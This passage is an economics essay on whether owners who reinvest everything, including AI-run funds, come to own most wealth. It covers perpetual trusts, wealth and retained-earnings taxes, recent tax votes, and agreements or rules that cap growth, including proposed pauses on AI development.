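| 3.3% for 59 years, minus £2,500 a year for litigation | £3.8 million |
| Actual result | £0.5 million to £1 million |

The rate of 3.3% comes from Lord Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, who said in 1831 that the estate had brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died. By his figures, it brought in only about £22,000 after 33 years. If the trustees had reinvested all the income at 3.3%, the yearly income would have nearly tripled.

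Much of the Thellusson trust's income evidently never reached the land fund. Up to 1819, outgoings took 64% of the rents and profits from the English estates, according to accounts cited by Seymour and Haggerty. The trust maintained a mansion with a staff that included a gamekeeper, and spent 15 years and more than £2,000 on a set of maps. Thellusson's sons collected rents for a 5% fee, although they knew little about farming. One trustee fled the country in 1809 over irregularities in his accounts, and a plantation in Grenada sold at a large loss in 1820. The fund was supposed to reinvest everything, but it reinvested far less because the people who ran it and drew income from it had no reason to keep costs down for heirs who weren't yet born.

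### How long the dead may decide

Thellusson's will was legal because it respected the rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from a late seventeenth-century case about the Duke of Norfolk's estate. Under this rule, a gift is void unless it is certain from the start that its ownership will be settled within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the gift is made. For example, a man can leave money to those of his grandchildren who reach 21, but he can't do the same for his great-great-grandchildren. His children are alive when he dies, so every grandchild will have reached 21 or died within 21 years of the last child's death.

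The rule against perpetuities limits trusts to about a century in practice, according to Lam (2019) in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*. It does so indirectly, by restricting how long ownership can stay unsettled. Hirsch and Wang (1992), in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*, think lawmakers have paid too much attention to time. A dead owner can also control how people use property, how trustees invest it and who receives it, and each kind of control does different harm. Thellusson's will supports their view, since his instruction to buy land probably slowed the fund's growth more than any time limit did.

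English law has since given private trusts much more freedom to accumulate income. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* replaced the old formula with a fixed period of 125 years for trusts created since April 2010, and abolished the limits on accumulation for new private trusts. These trusts can therefore accumulate income for up to 125 years. Charitable trusts can last for ever, but the Act normally limits their accumulation to 21 years or the donor's life.

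The effect of a time limit on a pure reinvestor depends on the rate of return. Suppose, as before, that a fund with 1% of all wealth reinvests everything while everyone else reinvests 80% of their income. The table shows the fund's share of wealth when the limit forces it to stop accumulating.

| Limit | Return of 5% | Return of 20% | Return of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 years | 1.2% | 2.3% | 40% |
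| 100 years | 2.7% | 36% | nearly 100% |
| 125 years | 3.4% | 60% | nearly 100% |

At the returns common in Thellusson's time, either the old rule or Parliament's 21-year limit is enough to keep such a fund small. At the returns some people expect from full automation, even the 21-year limit would take effect only after the fund had grown large. Both limits also end only the instruction to accumulate, so heirs who receive the money can keep reinvesting all of it.

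### Places that compete for trusts

Many American states go further than England and allow trusts that never end. Dobris, in *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities*, listed nine states in 2000 that had abandoned the rule at least in part. Lam traces the rush to 1995, when Delaware repealed the rule for everything except real estate. Alaska followed in 1997, and other states did the same to attract rich customers to their banks and trust companies. Some states have kept a limit but made it very long, such as the 1,000 years that Florida and Wyoming allow for certain trusts.

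Dobris explains why nobody stopped states from repealing their limits on perpetual trusts. Local bankers and lawyers gain business from a repeal, and most residents don't care. In Alaska, for example, few of the people who set up perpetual trusts live in the state. The banks and creditors who may lose out are in other states and have no organised lobby. The easiest way for another state to keep its trust business is to pass the same law.

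The same thing happens between countries. Bermuda's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* confined the rule against perpetuities to land in Bermuda and repealed the restrictions on accumulation. The Scottish Law Commission quotes an official report from Jersey that recommended updating the island's trust law to keep Jersey attractive for funds business. Shares and bonds, unlike land, can move to another jurisdiction, so a pure reinvestor needs only one reliable country that will enforce a perpetual trust.

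Few of today's perpetual trusts reinvest everything, however. Families use these "dynasty trusts" mainly to support their descendants while avoiding taxes and creditors. Lam objects to them because they give the dead power over the living, who might have better uses for the money. An owner who wants to accumulate forever may not need a trust. As Dobris points out, people accept without question that business corporations can last forever, and no accumulation act limits how long a company can retain its profits.

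### Funds built to grow for centuries

A few donors have tried to use compound interest over very long periods. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5%, spend about three quarters of the fund after 100 years and let the rest grow for another century. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after the first century and about £4 million after the second.

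By 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2.3 million. After inflation, these sums were 76 and 35 times the original gifts, or growth of 2.2% and 1.8% a year. If each city withdrew the share that Franklin planned, the underlying growth was nearer 2.9% and 2.5%. Neither fund averaged close to 5% a year, but both lasted the full 200 years, which makes them the best example of patient accumulation that worked.

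In the mid-twentieth century, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, put about $2.8 million into trusts, most of which were to accumulate for 500 or 1,000 years and then pay for the government of Pennsylvania. At 5% a year, $2.8 million would grow to about $110 quadrillion in 500 years. Pennsylvania's courts struck down the accumulation in the 1970s and let the income go to a Unitarian church organisation. The law caused this plan to fail, though the fund might not have survived another 400 years of trustees anyway.

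The Michigan businessman Wellington Burt's will was legal, but his estate still did badly. The will made his descendants wait to inherit until 21 years after the death of his last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime, which Lam reports took 91 years. The essayist Gwern estimates that, after inflation, the estate shrank from about $400 million to $100 million, though some of the money had left early through payments and legal defeats.

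American law also limits accumulation by private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one person, family or company. Since 1969 they have had to pay out a minimum each year, currently 5% of the average value of their investment assets. Reasonable administrative costs of their charitable work count towards this minimum. A foundation that earns a return of r and pays out exactly the minimum reinvests 1 − 0.05/r of its income. That is 29% at a return of 7%, 75% at 20% and 95% at 100%, so fast growth would weaken this restriction too.

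### Twelve thousand years at 2%

*A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes a challenge from the economist Robin Hanson to people who say they care about the distant future. A 2% annual return over 12,000 years multiplies an investment by about 10^103. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the recipients will exist and get the money, the expected return is still more than 10^100 times the investment. Hanson asks how people who aren't eager to invest this way can claim to care about those recipients at all.

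Gwern replied that institutions fail too often for this to work. He cites an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations disappear within a century. The chance of surviving 120 centuries is then 0.01^120, or 10^−240, which is small enough to cancel even Hanson's enormous return. He adds that none of the endowed temples and hospitals of the Greco-Roman world seems to have survived, and that few waqfs have.

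A death rate of 99% a century is about 4.5% a year, so a fund that earns 2% a year would shrink by about 2.6% a year in expectation. Its expected value would grow only if the death rate were below about 86% a century. Hanson's one chance in a thousand implies a rate of less than 6% a century.

The historical record doesn't fit either number well. All ten of Oxford's non-monastic colleges from 1500 still exist, which would be almost impossible if each had faced a 99% risk of closing every century. But choosing Oxford introduces survivorship bias. England has had unusually continuous property rights, and even there, Oxford's monastic colleges closed under Henry VIII. Nobody has a complete list of the endowments that existed in 1500, so nobody can calculate a reliable closure rate from the survivors. Gwern notes a similar bias in financial returns. The 7% a year that investors used to quote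 for shares left out markets such as tsarist Russia's, where investors lost everything. He thinks 2% may be closer for the twentieth century.

Extrapolating an average death rate over 12,000 years is also a mistake if some funds are much safer than others. Suppose 99 out of 100 funds face Gwern's death rate and the other faces Hanson's. The chance that a randomly chosen fund lasts 1,000 years is then about 0.6%, almost entirely because of the safe one. If every fund faced Gwern's rate, the chance would be 10^−20.

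A related objection, from Philip Trammell, is that waqfs did not fail independently. If a conquest that destroys every waqf in a region has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, any waqf there has a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Even if a billion waqfs all vanished in one conquest, it would be wrong to conclude that a waqf's chance of lasting that long was below one in a billion. Gwern answered that the waqfs had separate managers, purposes and property, so their failures still count as evidence. They do, but a thousand closures in one conquest are much weaker evidence than a thousand in different places and centuries.

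Gwern's more practical point is that strict rules may leave a fund serving a purpose that no longer matters, while loose rules let later managers redirect the money, as conservative critics accuse the Ford Foundation's managers of having done. Either way, the founder's plan can fail even if the fund survives. For a fund that reinvests everything, loose rules are the main danger. The instruction "reinvest everything" doesn't go out of date as easily as "support this monastery", but it gives each new generation of managers a larger sum that they may be tempted to spend.

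Even a correct death rate would not be enough to determine whether accumulators gain a larger share of wealth. War, revolution and inflation also destroy spenders' property, so they may not change anyone's share. The seizures of 845 and the 1530s, however, targeted particular owners because of their wealth. Funds also lose more to fees and dishonest trustees than people who manage their own money do. A fund growing at Hanson's 2% a year would not increase its share if the world economy also grew by 2% a year.

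## Taxes on wealth, returns and retained earnings

A government can tax a fortune every year for as long as the fortune exists. Whether this stops pure reinvestors from coming to own everything depends mostly on what the government taxes and who gets the revenue.

### Where the revenue goes

In the growth equation introduced earlier, a flat levy on wealth lowers every owner's growth rate by the same amount if the government spends the revenue on consumption. The gap in growth rates stays at (sA − sB)r, which is 4 percentage points between a pure reinvestor and an owner with s = 0.8 at a return of 20%. A 2% levy narrows this gap to 3.6 points if the second owner pays it out of income and then spends a fifth of what is left.

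A tax on returns at rate τ always narrows the gap in growth rates, to (1 − τ)(sA − sB)r, but closes it only at a rate of 100%. It also stays more effective than a wealth tax when growth speeds up, because a wealth tax then takes a smaller share of income. A 2% wealth levy takes 40% of an owner's income at a return of 5%, 10% at a return of 20%, and only 2% at a return of 100%.

Sharing the revenue equally changes where the process ends. Suppose half the population are pure reinvestors, the other half have s = 0.8, and the government pays everyone the same amount from a 2% levy. Let x be the reinvestors' share of all wealth. The 4-point growth gap raises x by 0.04x(1 − x) a year. The reinvestors pay in 0.02x of all wealth and get back half the revenue, which is 0.01. Together,

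x′ = 0.04x(1 − x) + 0.02(0.5 − x)

At x = 0.5 the payments cancel out and the reinvestors' share rises by a percentage point a year. At x = 0.9 they pay in much more than they get back, and their share falls. The share stops changing where 4x² − 2x − 1 = 0, which gives x = (1 + √5)/4, or about 81%. This limit applies to the combined share of all pure reinvestors, however many there are.

The table gives the share at which they settle for other levies and returns.

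| Yearly levy, shared equally | Return of 5% | Return of 20% | Return of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 89% | 98% |
| 2% | 62% | 81% | 95% |
| 4% | 56% | 71% | 91% |
| 8% | 53% | 62% | 84% |

The limit is lower if the reinvestors are a tiny minority, or a few AI-run funds that receive no payments. They then pay the levy and get almost nothing back, so their share settles at 1 minus the ratio of the levy to the growth gap. At a 20% return, their share would settle at 50% with a 2% levy, and a levy of 4% or more would eventually shrink it to almost nothing.

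All these figures assume that people keep the payments as capital. If the spenders consume half of each payment, the reinvestors in the first example end up with 90% instead of 81%. If the spenders consume the whole payment, the limit disappears. A government can guard against such spending by restricting withdrawals. Under a 2025 American law, for example, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028, and the child generally can't withdraw the money before turning 18.

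### Progressive rates and patient households

In Becker's model, the most patient household ends up with all the capital. In 1997 the economist Pierre-Daniel Sarte showed that a progressive income tax can prevent this. A household keeps saving as long as the after-tax return on one more dollar exceeds its discount rate. As the household gets richer, its marginal tax rate rises and that return falls until it equals the discount rate. Each household therefore stops saving at its own level of wealth, and less patient households keep some capital.

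Suppose capital earns 10% before tax and the marginal tax rate rises by 20 percentage points for each $100,000 of yearly income. A household with a discount rate of 4% stops saving when its marginal rate reaches 60%, at an income of $300,000. A household with a discount rate of 6% stops at a marginal rate of 40%, at an income of $200,000. If all their income comes from capital, the first household owns $3 million and the second owns $2 million. Under a flat tax, both households would face the same after-tax return, and only the more patient one would be willing to maintain its wealth at that return.

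The mechanism relies on households that stop saving when the reward gets too small, but a pure reinvestor never stops. If the top marginal tax rate is 60%, it still keeps at least 40 cents of every extra dollar it earns, so its wealth continues to grow after the other two have stopped growing theirs.

A progressive tax can limit a pure reinvestor only if it taxes the reinvestor enough more than its rivals to make their growth rates equal. Against a spender with s = 0.8 who pays an average rate of 25%, the reinvestor would have to pay 40%. The brackets would also have to rise with average income, or the spender would eventually reach the top bracket too and the reinvestor would again grow faster. The tax office would also have to add up everything an owner controls. Otherwise the owner could divide a fortune among a thousand companies or AI agents, each in the lowest bracket.

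### Taxes on profits that companies keep

In 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt persuaded Congress to tax retained earnings directly. A company paid 7% on the earnings it kept, up to a tenth of its profit, and the rate rose in steps to 27% on anything it kept beyond 60% of its profit. A company that kept all its profit paid 20.5% of that profit in tax, and one that kept 80% paid 15.1%. At a return of 20%, and ignoring other taxes, the first company would grow by 15.9% a year and the second by 13.0%. The tax narrowed the gap between their growth rates from 4 percentage points to 2.9, but a company still grew fastest by keeping everything, because even at the top rate it could reinvest 73 cents of each extra dollar it kept.

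Companies raised their dividends, and business leaders blamed the tax for the recession of 1937. Congress cut the tax to a token rate in 1938 and soon let it lapse. Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard later used the episode to identify which companies most needed their own profits to fund investment. Some companies kept their earnings even at the highest tax rates, and their investment depended closely on their cash flow, which suggests that they couldn't easily raise money elsewhere. Taxing retained earnings limits the growth of such companies. William Christie and Vikram Nanda found that share prices rose on average on news of the tax, as Jensen's theory of wasted cash would predict.

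The United States still has an accumulated earnings tax of 20%, but it applies only to profits that a company keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business to help its shareholders avoid income tax. Most companies can keep $250,000 without justifying it. A company can also keep profits for definite plans, such as building a new factory, so the tax falls on idle cash rather than expansion.

South Korea made a similar distinction in 2015. Under one option, large companies paid 10% on the amount by which their investment, wage increases and dividends fell short of 80% of their income. A company that earned 100 and spent 60 on these paid 2. The successor tax in 2018 no longer counted dividends, after complaints that the first version had helped shareholders more than workers. Taiwan has taxed undistributed profits since 1998, at 10% and later 5%, but now exempts profits that companies reinvest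 in buildings, equipment or technology. Estonia does the opposite of what Roosevelt did and taxes profits only when companies pay them out.

Governments mostly tax hoarding and encourage reinvestment. If they forced companies to pay out their profits, owners could still reinvest the dividends, and total investment might not fall much. When the United States cut its top tax rate on dividends from 38.6% to 15% in 2003, companies paid out more, but Danny Yagan found that their investment didn't change relative to that of similar companies the cut didn't affect.

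### Saving less or reporting less

Taxes on wealth can reduce the wealth people report without changing how much they save. The clearest evidence comes from Switzerland, where each canton sets its own rate. Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that when a canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43% within six years. About a quarter of the rise came from people moving in and a fifth from higher house prices. Extra saving could explain only a small part of the rest. Swiss banks don't report their customers' holdings to the tax office, so the researchers suspect that people declared more of what they already had.

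Sweden taxed wealth until 2007, and David Seim studied how many people there reported wealth just below the tax threshold. He estimated an elasticity of between 0.09 and 0.27, so a new 1% levy would reduce reported wealth by at most about 0.3%. That is less than a hundredth of the Swiss response. His method captures quick adjustments near the threshold but not the effect of saving less over many years, and Swedish banks, unlike Swiss ones, reported to the tax office. The response he found came from avoidance and evasion rather than reduced saving.

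Colombia's wealth tax gave people an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because crossing a threshold raised the tax on their entire fortune. Juliana Londoño-Vélez and Javier Ávila-Mahecha found that many people reported wealth just below the thresholds, partly by inflating their debts. A later amnesty revealed that about two fifths of the richest 0.01% had been evading tax, and that these evaders had hidden about a third of their wealth abroad.

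The best evidence that wealth taxes affect wealth itself comes from Denmark. Its top rate was 2.2%, one of the highest in the world, until a 1989 reform cut the rate and gave married couples a larger exemption. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues compared couples with single people, and people who gained from the lower rate with people whose bill was already limited by a ceiling on total taxes. After eight years, the tax cut had raised the wealth of the moderately rich by roughly 20% and that of the very rich by roughly 30%. Some of the increase is mechanical, since a tax rate one percentage point lower leaves a fortune about 8% larger after eight years even if its owner changes nothing.

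By contrast, a Norwegian study by Marius Ring found that households saved more when they owed more wealth tax. It compared households on either side of boundaries where similar homes had different official values. Those who owed more funded the extra saving mostly by working more, perhaps because they had a savings target for old age.

None of these studies looked at owners who save everything regardless of the tax. Because their saving doesn't change, the tax affects their wealth only through the money they pay and whatever they do to avoid paying. Avoidance probably helps large owners most, because a holding structure that reduces tax costs about the same for $10 billion as for $100 million.

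### Votes in 2025 and 2026

In France, the best-known proposal comes from the economist Gabriel Zucman. As MoneyVox's *Budget 2027* (2026) explains, it would require about 1,800 households to pay at least 2% of their net wealth in tax each year, counting the taxes they already pay. Supporters expect it to raise €15 billion to €25 billion a year, but others dispute this. Unlike the wealth tax that France abolished in 2018, it would cover stakes in the owner's own business.

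This kind of minimum tax would remove a tax advantage of retaining earnings. Suppose two owners have holding companies that earn 10% a year. One withdraws a fifth of the income and pays 30% tax on it, which comes to 0.6% of their wealth. The other withdraws nothing and pays no personal tax. With the minimum, both would pay 2% of their wealth.

The National Assembly passed the tax in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it. The Assembly then voted it down in October 2026. The budget's general rapporteur, Philippe Juvin, warned that taxing unsold and hard-to-sell assets might be unconstitutional and could hurt innovation. *Budget 2027* (Jacquot, 2026) reports that in November the Senate's right and centre again rejected both the 2% minimum and the return of the old wealth tax.

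The Dutch debate is about when to tax gains. The government had planned to tax the yearly rise in the value of people's investments, whether or not they sold them. The lower house passed the bill, but the Senate postponed its vote amid speculation that two governing parties would oppose it (Darroch, 2026, *Setback for asset tax plan as BBB threatens to force Senate vote*). The cabinet then proposed to tax most gains only when the investments are sold, at 36%. The finance ministry expects this delay to cost about €15 billion up to 2035 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *The box 3 tax changes*).

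The change matters a lot to a pure reinvestor, which has no need to sell. Suppose €1 million grows by 20% a year for 20 years. If the owner pays a 36% tax on each year's gain, it becomes €11.1 million. If the owner pays the same tax only when selling everything at the end, €24.9 million is left. An owner who never sells has €38.3 million. A tax on sales falls mainly on people who sell in order to spend, so it works much like a tax on consumption.

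The lower house passed the new version in November 2026, with enough opposition support that it may also pass the Senate (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede Kamer stemt in met box 3-belasting op vermogenswinst*, 2026). Senators questioned experts about the risks of introducing it in 2029 (Eerste Kamer, *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3*, 2026). The debate is scheduled for 14 and 15 December, if the government answers the senators' questions in time (Eerste Kamer, *Nieuws uit de commissies van 1 december 2026*, 2026).

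California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion. Voters rejected it in November 2026 by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). Opponents spent $378 million to defeat it, less than 0.4% of the $100 billion its backers expected it to raise. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets and can be undone only by another popular vote. The same autumn, voters in Washington and Colorado backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026), but those taxes hardly affect a founder whose fortune consists of unsold shares.

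A one-off payment would have changed little in the long run anyway. A fortune that earns 20% a year recovers from a 5% loss in about three months, and its growth rate stays the same.

Norway has kept its yearly wealth tax, with a top rate of 1.1%, and owners often need dividends to pay it. Because the law values shares at 80% of their worth, the sole owner of a company worth 100 million kroner owes about 0.9 million on the shares at the top rate. Dividends are taxed at almost 38%, so the company has to pay out about 1.4 million to cover the wealth tax. If it earns 10 million a year, it can reinvest at most 86% of its earnings.

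The United States has moved towards taxing institutions that accumulate wealth. Since 2017 the richest private universities have paid 1.4% of their investment income in tax. For tax years beginning after 2025, the rate rises to 4% for those with more than $750,000 of endowment per student and to 8% for those with more than $2 million. At the top rate, a university that earns 10% a year and always spends 5% of its endowment would grow by 4.2% a year, compared with 5% without the tax. It could also move to a lower rate by enrolling more students. The House of Representatives voted to tax the investment income of the largest private foundations at 10%, but the Senate removed this from the bill.

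### Taxing capital under full automation

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital. They argue that full automation makes redistribution easier in one respect, because governments no longer need to preserve people's incentive to work hard. They would also tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones. People care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they expected to live to spend. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing the living. But an inheritance tax doesn't apply to a company or an AI agent that never dies.

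Trammell acknowledges in a later note that a flat consumption tax with the revenue shared equally distorts nobody's choices in an economy that grows only by adding capital. He adds that it would still let capital become completely concentrated. Elsewhere, the essay argues that a progressive tax on consumption is roughly equivalent to one on capital income, because people eventually consume every dollar they invest. A pure reinvestor is an exception because it would never pay the consumption tax, though it might well receive a share of the revenue.

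Trammell and Patel's most direct answer to pure reinvestors is a minimum spending rate, like the payout rule for American foundations but applied to individuals. If everyone has to spend at least 20% of their income and the state confiscates any shortfall, then at a 20% return a pure reinvestor's wealth grows by 16% a year, as fast as that of an owner who saves 80% of their income. The reinvestor's share then stays where it was when the rule began. Trammell and Patel describe the rule as a clumsy 100% tax on saving above a certain level.

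The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that nobody has defined spending and that the rule would cause enormous waste. The first objection seems stronger to me. An owner could fund research, buy political influence or give money to a friendly fund, and call all of it consumption. The second applies less to an owner that wants nothing, since it loses the same amount whether it buys a yacht or lets the state take the money.

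In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that taxing capital would hurt workers for as long as there are workers. In his model, people save only if they earn some minimum return after tax. If that minimum is 4%, a 20% tax on returns means that capital must earn 5% before tax, so owners build less capital until its return rises that far. In a Cobb–Douglas economy where capital's share of income is a third, and ignoring depreciation, the capital stock shrinks by 28% and wages fall by 11%. Giving workers all the revenue would replace only about 85% of what they lost. He adds that owners couldn't avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital, but they could still avoid it by not saving.

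Economists have long made arguments like Albrecht's. In the 1980s Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley separately concluded that the best long-run tax on capital is zero, though Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that this fails in many versions of the same models. The zero-tax result also depends on people saving less when returns are low. Pure reinvestors save everything they have left after tax, so the more wealth they own, the less total saving depends on the after-tax return.

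The tax would still slow growth even if no owner reacted to it. Trammell and Patel accept that the slowdown would be larger under full automation than today, because saving would then determine how fast the economy grows. If owners who reinvest everything pay a 2% levy and the recipients consume it, growth falls from 20% to 18% a year. After 20 years the economy is 29% smaller than it would have been without the levy, but still 27 times its starting size. Such growth is roughly why Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could support everyone in comfort. He cares less about the remaining inequality, except where wealth turns into power.

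In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour taxes on consumption while humans still do most of the consuming. If autonomous AI systems come to absorb a growing share of resources for their own purposes, such taxes would miss much of the economy, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments treat these systems like a fishery. A government that takes more now has a smaller stock to take from later, so the best tax rate depends on how patient humans are.

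### When capital can leave

A country that taxes capital when other countries don't do the same may lose it. Owners rarely move factories, but they can build new ones elsewhere, and high returns speed up this shift. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new income into the other country, it will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a return of 5%, or about five months at a return of 100%. Rapid obsolescence speeds up the shift further because the old factories soon lose their value.

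Full automation would also remove a reason for capital to stay in a country that taxes it. A factory today needs skilled workers nearby, but a robot factory could operate in an empty desert, in international waters or in space. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the revenue-maximizing tax rate to fall just when redistribution matters most, unless governments coordinate. Coordination would be hard because each government gains by undercutting the others' tax rates.

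People move less readily than capital does. Using Danish and Swedish records, Jakobsen and colleagues estimated in a later study that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of very rich residents by only about 2% in the long run. The Swiss response was much larger, but people there may be able to cut their tax bill just by moving to the next canton. Governments can also tax people who leave. Norway tightened its exit tax in 2024, and emigrants with large unsold gains must now pay tax on them within 12 years. Mowshowitz expects wealth taxes to drive owners out of a place like California, but he thinks the major powers could enforce one worldwide if they wanted to, by using capital controls and putting pressure on smaller countries.

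Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. But a land tax can't raise more than the land earns, because nobody would want to own a plot that costs more in tax than it brings in. Natural resources earn about 5% of income, and even a tax that took that whole share would take nothing from the returns on machines.

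## Agreements and rules that cap growth

A cap forbids growth beyond some limit, whereas a tax makes growth more expensive. The limit can apply to an owner's size, its reinvestment rate or what it may build. Competitors can agree on a cap, and governments can impose one by law or treaty.

### Why owners might agree and then cheat

Suppose two owners each hold half of all wealth, earn 20% a year and reinvest everything because each is afraid of falling behind. If both agree to reinvest only 80% of their returns, their shares stay the same and each can spend 4% of its wealth a year. But if one secretly goes back to reinvesting everything, it holds about 60% of the wealth after ten years. Owners who care enough about their share therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, even though both would rather keep it than have both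 break it.

Penalties can make the agreement hold. Cheating adds 4 percentage points to an owner's growth rate. If an owner loses 10% of its wealth each time the other catches it cheating, cheating no longer raises its growth rate once the chance of detection exceeds 40% a year. With a penalty of 40%, a 10% chance is enough. An owner then grows fastest at a reinvestment rate of 0.8, the highest the agreement allows.

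An agreement to cap growth appeals mainly to owners who reinvest out of fear. In Cole and colleagues' model, families save heavily to win good marriages for their sons. They could all gain by agreeing to save half their income and draw lots for the matches. An owner that never wants to spend gains nothing from such an agreement, so the others would have to force it to join.

### An outsider that ignores the cap

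Suppose a coalition with 90% of all wealth agrees to grow by only 5% a year, and one outsider with the other 10% grows by 30%. To catch up, the outsider has to grow ninefold relative to the coalition. The gap in growth rates is 25 percentage points, so with continuous compounding this takes ln 9 / 0.25 = 8.8 years. After another 8.8 years, the outsider has 90% of all wealth.

The coalition can use sanctions to slow the outsider's growth. Suppose every dollar the sanctions cost the outsider also costs the coalition a dollar in lost trade. The table shows how much the coalition has to give up to stop the outsider's share from rising.

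| Years before the coalition acts | Outsider's share by then | Yearly cost to the coalition, share of its wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 12% | 4% |
| 3 | 19% | 8% |
| 6 | 33% | 25% |
| 8.8 | 50% | No amount is enough |

The coalition could instead drop its cap and grow by 30% too. The outsider's share would then stay at the level it had reached.

A cap is therefore most likely to hold when:

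- everyone who could grow quickly has joined;
- members notice a breach early;
- punishment costs the punishers little;
- members control something that outsiders need.

Sanctions on small tax havens meet the third condition today. Trammell and Patel explain that these countries' workforces keep their economies small, so others can punish them without losing much themselves. Under full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

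### How early is early enough

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the lagging country cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so if it starts cheating after two years, it needs only 5.7 months.

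In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. Compared with complying, cheating gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it.

As the time available for detection shrinks, the countries need more inspections to keep that chance at 32%. Neither will pay more for inspections than it gains from the agreement, and after 18.9 months the necessary inspections cost more than that. The agreement can last 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it can't work even at the start if they cost twice as much.

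Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. Inspectors' time is also limited because the agreement restricts research but not the number of chips. A pause that also froze the number of chips would give inspectors more time, as long as nobody could build chips in secret.

### Compute, energy and land

A coalition could try to cap growth by limiting an input that every fast-growing economy needs. The table applies the four conditions to computing power (compute), energy and land.

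| | Compute | Energy | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | The few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Almost every country, because the sun shines everywhere | Every country with room for factories |
| How soon members would notice a breach | Soon for a giant data centre, later for chips spread over many small sites | Soon for large power plants and solar farms | Soon, because satellites can photograph building sites |
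| What punishment costs | Lost chip sales | Higher fuel prices if the target exports fuel | Lost trade or a war, since outsiders build on their own land |
| Whether outsiders can manage alone | Not for years | Yes, once they can make solar panels | Usually |

Compute comes closest to meeting all four conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that members ban exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement and pressure those countries through diplomacy and economic sanctions.

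But control over compute may weaken with time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that dangerous AI may come to require less computing power, so more actors could break an agreement. They define an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing power at which a policy stops working. A cap on growth would have the same weakness if outsiders learned to build profitable robots with older chips.

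Land is the hardest of the three to use as a cap, because robot factories could eventually leave national territory altogether.

### Rules that limit size

Under American competition law, a company can win a whole market by selling a better product, but it can't keep rivals out by unfair means or buy them if that would substantially reduce competition. These rules mainly restrain the largest company in each market, and they do little to stop it from reinvesting its own profits.

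Antitrust laws also restrict control of a market rather than total wealth. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the shareholders received shares in all the successor companies. John D. Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the stock, became richer as share prices rose. A pure reinvestor could own a tenth of every industry without dominating any. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* describes AI-run conglomerates that grow this way, by always putting their profits into the next best market.

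American banks face a more explicit limit. Since 1994, regulators generally can't approve a purchase of a bank in another state if the buyer would end up with more than 10% of the country's deposits. The rule applies only to acquisitions, so a bank can still pass 10% by attracting customers. An exception for failing banks let JPMorgan Chase buy First Republic in 2023. Even under a strict 10% limit, ten pure reinvestors could together hold all the deposits.

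In 2018, after a scandal over fake accounts, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets, and it kept the cap until June 2025. JPMorgan Chase, which had no such cap, grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. The cap held because Wells Fargo couldn't operate without its regulator's approval, but it didn't limit the bank's owners.

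Competition law can also prevent competitors from agreeing to cap their growth. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Six days later, four subscribers sued them. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue customers get less for their money if rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking the government for regulation.

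The companies find it hard to slow down alone. In July, senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs or at least permit them. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list opposition from President Trump among the obstacles, along with foreign competition and the pursuit of profit. The proposed slowdown concerns how fast AI models improve, so a company could comply and still reinvest all its profits in other things.

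### Limits on building data centres

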